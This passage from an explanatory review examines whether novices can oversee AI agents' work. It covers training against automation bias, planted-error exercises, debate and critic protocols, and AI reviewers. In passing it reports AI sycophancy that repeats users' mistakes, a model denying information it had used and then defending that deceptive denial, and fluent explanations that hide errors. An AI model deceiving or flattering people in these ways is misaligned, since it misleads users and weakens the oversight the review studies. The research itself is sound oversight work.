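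Pupils' ability to tell good prompts from poor ones, measured as d′, was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that pupils mainly became more likely to act when they noticed a problem. The workshop had used other subjects, so this habit seems to have carried over to science, at least for two days. The school assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils to the workshop, and 27 of those who attended missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start.

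Learning to write better prompts can also improve the AI's work without improving the reviewer's ability to check it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that when users included their own mistaken ranking in a conversation, the AI's advice often repeated the mistake, and the users' final results got worse. A lesson on AI and prompting made the AI copy wrong rankings less often, but users' errors still appeared in its advice. This problem particularly affects novices. If they ask an agent to confirm a mistaken assumption, it may do so.

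Two trials in Pakistan involved doctors trained in AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 71%, and those with only conventional resources scored 43%. The training may not explain this gap. GPT-4 barely helped the doctors in the trial that Sánchez reviews, but they already scored 74% without it, so they had far less room to improve.

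The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happened when the advice was wrong. Its 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult sound advice from ChatGPT on six cases. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors chose to consult the advice.

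Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. So doctors were still vulnerable to wrong suggestions after 20 hours of training. Neither trial included doctors without the training, so the training may have prevented a larger loss.

### Teaching where a particular AI fails

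General lessons teach people that an AI makes mistakes, but not which ones. More specific knowledge could help if the mistakes follow patterns that people can learn. Mozannar and colleagues had tried to teach such patterns, but this did not make people more accurate when they answered exam questions with a language model's help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why.

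They first checked whether there were any patterns to teach. They took exam questions and school maths problems that already had labels, such as the subject or the skill required, and calculated two numbers for each group of questions:

coverage = the AI's errors in the group / all of the AI's errors

error ratio = the AI's errors in the group / its correct answers in the group

Suppose an AI gets 40 of 200 questions wrong, and 10 of those errors are among 30 questions on fractions. The fractions group has a coverage of 25%, because it contains 10 of the 40 errors, and an error ratio of 0.5, because the AI got 10 of its questions wrong and 20 right. Stringham and colleagues considered a pattern worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the AI got at least a third of such questions wrong.

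For GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, five types of school maths problem met this standard and accounted for 38% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one type did, and it accounted for 11%. At least on these problems, a short lesson could teach people less about the better model's errors, because more of them fell outside any strong pattern.

Next they tested whether software could find the patterns without the labels. The simplest method, which usually did best, was to give GPT-4o all the questions an AI had got wrong and ask what they had in common. Another model rated each description from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the known pattern. The simple method's average score reached about 4.5 on one set of questions, while the average for the method from the earlier attempt never rose above 3.25. A description that scored 3 often left out something important, so the earlier participants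 may have learned from poor descriptions.

Finally, Stringham and colleagues repeated the teaching experiment but measured how well people predicted when the AI would fail, rather than how accurately they answered. Accuracy may not show what people have learned, because they can recognise that they shouldn't use the AI for a question and still be unable to answer it themselves.

The 20 participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. For each of 20 exam questions, they said that they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then read descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback and went through the same questions again. The descriptions were produced by the weaker method from the earlier attempt, so that the results could be compared with that attempt.

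Eighteen of the 20 improved. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points among people without graduate-level training in computer science and by 11 points among those with it. The effect varied greatly by subject, as the next table shows.

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
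| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| No taught pattern applies | 0% | 63% |

The descriptions named nearly all the subjects on which people improved, but none of those on which they got worse. People applied the lesson to new types of question, but often wrongly. On moral scenarios, participants predicted 16 times before the lesson that the AI would fail, and only three times after it. They had learned that the AI does well on sociology and seem to have applied this to moral questions, where it did badly.

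Some of the overall gain may come from learning how the test worked. The right response seems to have been "uncertain" when no taught pattern applied, and nobody had a reason to choose that before the lesson. If five of each person's 20 questions were of this kind, the rise from 0% to 63% on them would add about 16 points to the average, roughly the whole improvement. The study also had no comparison group, and participants took the second test in the same session.

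Predicting from the question that an agent will fail can help a reviewer decide where to look, but the reviewer still has to find the error in the finished work.

### Experiencing failures

A trainer can let people experience an AI's failures instead of describing them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During practice, half of the students also experienced two faults that the aid missed, and learned afterwards which faults they had overlooked.

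In the test that followed, the aid missed a fault after nine correct alarms. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures during training. The experienced group had also requested more information about the system while everything seemed normal (19 readings a minute against 14), so they were checking more, not just feeling more suspicious. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, apparently because one real failure had taught the first group as much as the training had taught the second.

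The training did not help with a different type of failure, in which the aid raised an alarm but gave a false diagnosis. When this happened at the end, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students experienced false diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust the specific function that failed. Someone who has caught an agent inventing a citation may check its citations from then on without checking its arithmetic more carefully.

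Students did not always catch the error after looking at the evidence. About a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had already called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. The experiment had only 23 usable participants and tested them on the same day as the training.

People may learn little from an AI's errors if nobody points them out. Midway through the image-sorting experiment, the accuracy of the AI's suggestions fell in steps from about 90% to 45%, and participants apparently got no feedback on which suggestions were wrong. They trusted the AI less for a while, but once its accuracy recovered, they did no better than before the drop.

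The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That may be too pessimistic about failures people have experienced themselves, but it fits what happened with the false diagnosis.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who settle on their own answer before seeing an AI's have something to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them decide before they saw it. The 199 participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these methods than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation, but they rated the most effective designs lowest. The methods change how people use an AI at that moment, so there is no reason to expect the effect to continue once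 the methods are removed.

Working out an answer before seeing an AI's does not show a person which of the two is right. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's limitations and then a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse said the AI had influenced them more than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so those who got worse did not seem to know that its influence was harmful. The exercise had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

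The teaching experts who tested EduPanel gave their own ratings first and still missed more than half of the planted errors. Novices have the further problem that their own answers are often wrong, so it may work better to ask them for something they can get right, such as a rough estimate or a condition that any correct answer must meet.

### Feedback and planted errors

Reviewers rarely find out which errors they missed, but a trainer who has planted the errors can tell them at once. Immediate feedback can at least improve calibration, the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one a person had written. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Feedback after each pair largely removed this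 problem within a single session of about 20 pairs. Accuracy also improved, but recognising who wrote a text is different from finding errors in it, so that improvement is weak evidence about reviewing.

Dissanayake and colleagues came closer to testing feedback on planted errors in code. Programmers repaired more of the hidden errors after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Each task had a different error, so what they learned carried over to new errors, but the benefit seemed to fade quickly.

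Schools have used planted errors to teach the subject itself. In *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples* (2015), McLaren, Adams and Mayer had 390 pupils study decimals. Some solved problems, while others found, explained and corrected mistakes in worked solutions. The two groups did equally well at first, but a week later the pupils who had corrected mistakes scored about a third of a standard deviation higher. The mistakes were typical of pupils, so a trainer preparing people to review an agent's work would need to collect mistakes that the agent makes.

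Having an AI point out errors does not replace this practice. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged false information much more accurately while they could discuss it with a chatbot, but their accuracy on new items without it declined over the four weeks of the study.

### A training exercise for one task

Suppose a gym has an agent write reports on its member surveys, and the employees who review the reports know no statistics. The following exercise combines the methods with the most support, but nobody has tested the combination.

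The trainer first teaches employees a small piece of the subject, for example that if one group of members answers a survey more often than another, an average over all the answers gives that group too much weight. The employees then look at a table of results without seeing the agent's report.

| | Received the survey | Answered | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday members | 200 | 100 | 80 |
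| Weekend members | 200 | 40 | 20 |

Before reading the report, they write down what they expect it to say. Satisfaction is 80% in one group and 50% in the other. The groups are equally large, so about 65% of all members are probably satisfied, if those who answered are typical of their group. They then read the report, which states that 71% of members are satisfied and that weekday and weekend members gave similar answers.

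Both claims are wrong. In the first, the agent divided the 100 satisfied members by the 140 who answered, and the second contradicts the table. The trainer included two errors because people who find one often overlook the next. The employees mark what they object to and how sure they are, and the trainer immediately shows them what they caught, what they missed and which objections were groundless.

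Half of the reports in the exercise should be correct, and some of these should contain results that look odd but are true. Otherwise employees could do well by objecting to everything. The errors should include several kinds that the agent has made, since experience with one kind may not help with another.

The gym could test the exercise by having ten employees each review eight new reports before the training and eight more a month later. Half the reports in each set would contain errors, giving 40 reviews of wrong reports and 40 of correct ones each time. The table shows two possible outcomes with the same catch rate.

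| | Objected to wrong reports | Objected to correct reports | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 0.6 |
| A month later, if employees are only more suspicious | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 0.5 |
| A month later, if they judge reports better | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 1.1 |

A second group of employees should review the same reports without the training, in case people improve through practice alone. The later reports should also include kinds of errors that the exercise didn't cover, such as a comparison with last year's survey whose question was worded differently. If employees catch the familiar errors but miss these, they can review routine reports, and the gym can ask someone who knows statistics to check any report that uses a new method.

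## Whether AI help can make up for a reviewer's missing expertise

A gym without a statistician could ask a second AI to look for errors in the agent's report. In the survey example, where the agent wrongly reported 71% satisfaction, this critic might object that weekday members counted for too much because they answered more often. In a debate, one AI would defend 71% and another 65%, and the employee would pick the winner. An AI could also explain how the agent arrived at 71%, list candidate answers such as 71%, 65% and 25% with a reason for each, or split the judgement into smaller questions, such as what share of each group answered.

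The reviewer still makes the decision, so AI help works only if a reviewer who could not have found an error alone can recognise it once the AI points it out, and can also tell when the AI is wrong to object.

### Critics and debates

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Early results were mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries in 2022 and in computer code in 2024, although the AI critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise.

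Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Short debates in 2022 did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Debates in 2023 did help, but the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. Some of the benefit probably came from learning what the text said, which a person reviewing an agent's work can usually do by opening the files. In later experiments where AI judges could see everything, the gains were small or absent.

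*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test with people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over claims about little-known technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea. Participants chose a side, read one debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants had a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the two claims whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

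The contrast is less clear than it looks because the debate group started below 50%, so people who dropped their first answer and guessed would have gained almost nine of the 16 points. The adviser's group could not have improved this way. The percentages also imply that only about 92 people read a debate to judge the same claim, too few to establish that 57.6% is better than chance. People's confidence did help indicate whether they were right. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate data with those from a similar experiment, people were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

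*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that reviewing an agent's work is usually like having a single adviser, because one model argues for its own answer. In the 2023 experiments, many of the mistakes judges made with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

An AI critic may help a judge even without a full debate. Elasky and colleagues used AI models to judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, and letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit. In the three pairings where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. Those judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many right ones as before.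 In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less when it had a critic.

Five pairings can't establish a general rule, and people may behave differently from AI judges. But the need to test a critic's claims suggests that a critique is more useful to a novice when it includes something the novice can check. If a critic says only that the billing program handles refunds incorrectly, a novice can only believe or disbelieve it. But if the critic adds that a member who pays $50 and gets $50 back still shows a balance of $50, the novice can run that case, which takes very little expertise even though finding it takes some. An objection that a statistical method doesn't suit the data is harder to turn into a test that a novice can run.

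These scalable oversight methods remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Explanations that do not expose errors

Most agents already explain their work, and a better model might be expected to give explanations that make its remaining errors easier to spot. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this with a measure they call error verifiability. Raters first judge whether an answer is right without seeing the model's explanation, which sorts the answers into four groups. Raters then judge with the explanation, and the measure averages their accuracy across the groups:

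v = ¼ × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)

Here a₁ is accuracy on wrong answers that raters had accepted without the explanation, a₂ on wrong answers they had rejected, a₃ on right answers they had accepted, and a₄ on right answers they had rejected. A rater who accepts everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.5, however often the model is right. If the model is right 90% of the time, that rater's ordinary accuracy would be 90%.

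Across seven models and five sets of mathematical and factual questions, the more accurate models tended to have the lowest verifiability. Training made two small models far more accurate, but their verifiability stayed flat or fell. Early in one model's training, explanations led raters to reject 72% of the first group of wrong answers to school maths problems. After the model was trained on preferences between answers, this fell to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made all the explanations more fluent and so removed clues that something was wrong.

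Another possible reason is that a more accurate model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are on harder questions, where any rater would struggle. Sorting the answers by how raters did without the explanation only partly corrects for this. The better models also made fewer errors, so people could still accept fewer wrong answers in total.

Nearly all the raters were AI models. In a check with humans, 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths and English test judged answers to competition problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

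Rewriting the explanations in a simpler or more structured style did not reliably help, and neither did wording uncertain answers less confidently. Two methods that added information each raised verifiability by about 0.02 to 0.09. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several others to the same question and pointed out where they disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and flagged the doubtful ones. An explanation written by the agent that made the mistake seems to be a poor source of evidence about that mistake.

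### When help makes people repeat the model's errors

People and AI often make different mistakes, so a person could in principle correct many of an AI's errors without being more accurate than the AI overall. The largest test of this idea is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026). It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which statements about a culture were true.

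Three people judged each item without help, and three more judged it with each of two kinds of AI help. Each group's answer was the most common one among its three members. In one condition, Claude Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid Claude's confidence to discourage people from simply picking its top answer. In the other condition, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the person.

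Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items and Claude on 65.3%. People were right and Claude was wrong on 12.7% of items. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0% of the time.

Candidate answers hardly changed people's overall accuracy, but they changed which items people got right. The table below converts the published percentages into counts per 1,000 items.

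| | Items | People right without help | People right with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Claude wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

On the items Claude got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On those it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. Claude was right almost twice as often as it was wrong, so the smaller gain nearly made up for the larger loss:

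change in accuracy = 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

Overall accuracy can rise while review gets worse. People who copied all of Claude's answers would have scored 65.3%, better than they did alone, but would have corrected none of its errors. With candidate answers, always choosing the right source would have given only about 72%, because people had fewer corrections left to contribute.

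Splitting the task into smaller questions had a similar effect. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong by itself fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the culture questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying what it lacked.

People still followed Claude's mistakes when they were offered alternatives. In the deception task, they chose between yes and no. When Claude's preferred answer was wrong and the right answer was also on the list, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. In one conversation, an assistant assumed that a user was male in its answer about the user's risk of an eating disorder, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three people without help recognised the deception. Claude argued that the denial was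 truthful, and two of the three people who saw its candidate answers agreed.

This looks like automation bias, but the comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the change. Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate studies and could not show that people were randomly assigned to them. They also defined Claude's errors by the answers it gave when working alone, which sometimes differed from the advice people saw. On one set of factual questions, where candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 points, Claude could search the web when working alone but not when advising, so weak advice may explain part of the loss. On questions about when to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

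The participants were crowdworkers, and the study did not compare people with more and less knowledge of each subject, so it can't show whether this kind of help closes the gap between novices and experts. Specialists might have kept more of their own corrections, as the very experienced radiologists did when software marked harmless spots.

Shi and colleagues tested software that chose between the person's answer and the model's. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Similarly, an earlier AI critic of code improved people's performance, but the pair did no better than the AI alone. The researchers suggest showing people evidence without the model's verdict, which led people to rely on the AI more appropriately in an earlier fact-checking study.

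### AI reviewers and the conventions of a field

A company could also have an AI review the work alone and ask a person to judge only the problems it flags. This helps only where the reviewing AI has knowledge the agent lacked. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Claude's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's, so a second model could offer fewer corrections than a person could.

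In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted bugs that violated only a convention of a particular field. One program calculated part of a year's insurance premium by always dividing by 365 days, when the convention was to use the year's actual length. For a leap-year policy costing $732, half a year's cover should cost $366, but the program would charge $367. Claude caught this bug in all five attempts, probably because a fixed 365 is a well-known warning sign in code. It never caught the bug in a program that estimated interest rates along a straight line where bond markets use a logarithmic method. Each time, it raised a different concern and declared the program correct.

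Zietsman then gave five more programs to four AI reviewers, five times each. The table shows how many times each reviewer caught the bug.

| Convention that the program broke | Claude | OpenAI's Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jets must keep 30 minutes of reserve fuel and piston aircraft 45 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The external cause of an injury cannot be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
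| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| How to calculate the check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A rule for billing electricity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel program had swapped the two reserve times. Claude missed the error and, in all five attempts, stated the swapped figures as the official rule. A novice who asked it for help would have become more confident in a dangerous error. Asking Gemini as well would have shown that the two models disagreed, but a second opinion would not have helped with the diagnosis rule, which no reviewer knew.

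These tests show that gaps exist but don't measure how common they are. One researcher chose a handful of bugs to test the idea, and two of the four reviewers ran on Anthropic's models. Every program contained a bug, so the tests could not measure false alarms. No people reviewed the same programs, and a programmer from outside aviation would probably have missed the swapped reserves too.

### What AI and human reviewers each find

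*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* compares AI and human reviewers on real mistakes. Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) took 72 data analyses by graduate students at the University of Michigan. About five fellow students had reviewed each analysis, and the course instructor had checked those reviews and added comments. Four versions of a Claude agent, each with different instructions, then reviewed the same reports and code.

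Each version found only about a third of the problems that people had raised. But the agents also found serious errors that people had overlooked, often in code that ran normally while computing the wrong thing. In one epidemic model, recovered people were supposed to lose their immunity over time, but the code calculated how many lost it from the number currently infected instead of the number recovered. All four agents noticed this error, which every human reviewer had missed. In another project, the students sensed that part of a model fitted badly, and the agents identified the faulty variable that caused it.

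People raised 271 problems that all four agents missed. The largest groups concerned the report's argument (29%) and the interpretation of its statistics (28%). Another 6% required knowledge of the subject or its data, such as recognising that a share-price series had not been adjusted for stock splits. The agents could check whether a calculation followed the method but were worse at judging whether the method answered the question.

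Giving an agent a checklist of good practice changed which problems it found but did not bring its reviews closer to the human ones. One agent with a checklist objected to a lack of comparisons with simpler models in about 13 of 16 projects from one semester, while the agent without a checklist never raised this as a major objection. But only the agent without a checklist noticed that one group had changed its model's settings without rebuilding the model, so the group's comparison of two models had probably tested the old one twice.

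Lee and colleagues verified several of the errors that only AI had found, but some of the unverified ones may have been false alarms. An AI also matched the two sets of reviews, and the researchers considered 75% of the matches they checked clearly correct. People may have had the knowledge to catch the coding errors but missed them because they didn't read the code closely, in which case the AI mainly made up for a lack of effort.

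In one comparison, AI also did better than more experienced reviewers in some respects. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people made nearly nine on average, so the AI may have scored higher by listing only its best points. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something no human reviewer had mentioned.

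The AI reviewers often went wrong by misunderstanding a subfield's conventions, losing track of long documents or exaggerating small faults. Two AI reviewers also shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

### Which missing knowledge an AI supplies

An AI can most plausibly supply widely published knowledge and apply it thoroughly. It could have found the wrong quarter in the grocery accounts in seconds by comparing every number with the right year's records. It might also have noticed the near-zero correlations that all 20 people overlooked in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. Nobody has tested either case, and the reviewer would have to ask for the comparison or use an AI that makes it routinely.

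Rules that exist only inside one company are different, because no model could have learned them from public text. But an expert may need to supply each rule only once. In Zietsman's first attempt at the insurance test, the program's description accidentally stated the convention, and Claude compared the code with it. A hospital could write down its rules for diagnosis codes and give them to every reviewer, human or AI, though someone would still have to know when a rule was missing.

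AI help is least useful to someone who can't judge it. Specialists in each paper's subfield rated the peer reviews, spending about nine and a half minutes on each criticism. Two in five criticisms from even the best AI reviewer failed at least one of the three tests. A novice who receives five objections to a report therefore needs some way to tell which deserve attention. If an objection comes with a case to run or a line to compare with its source, the novice can often settle it alone. If it concerns what the results mean or whether the agent answered the right question, the novice would still need an expert, such as the gym's statistician.
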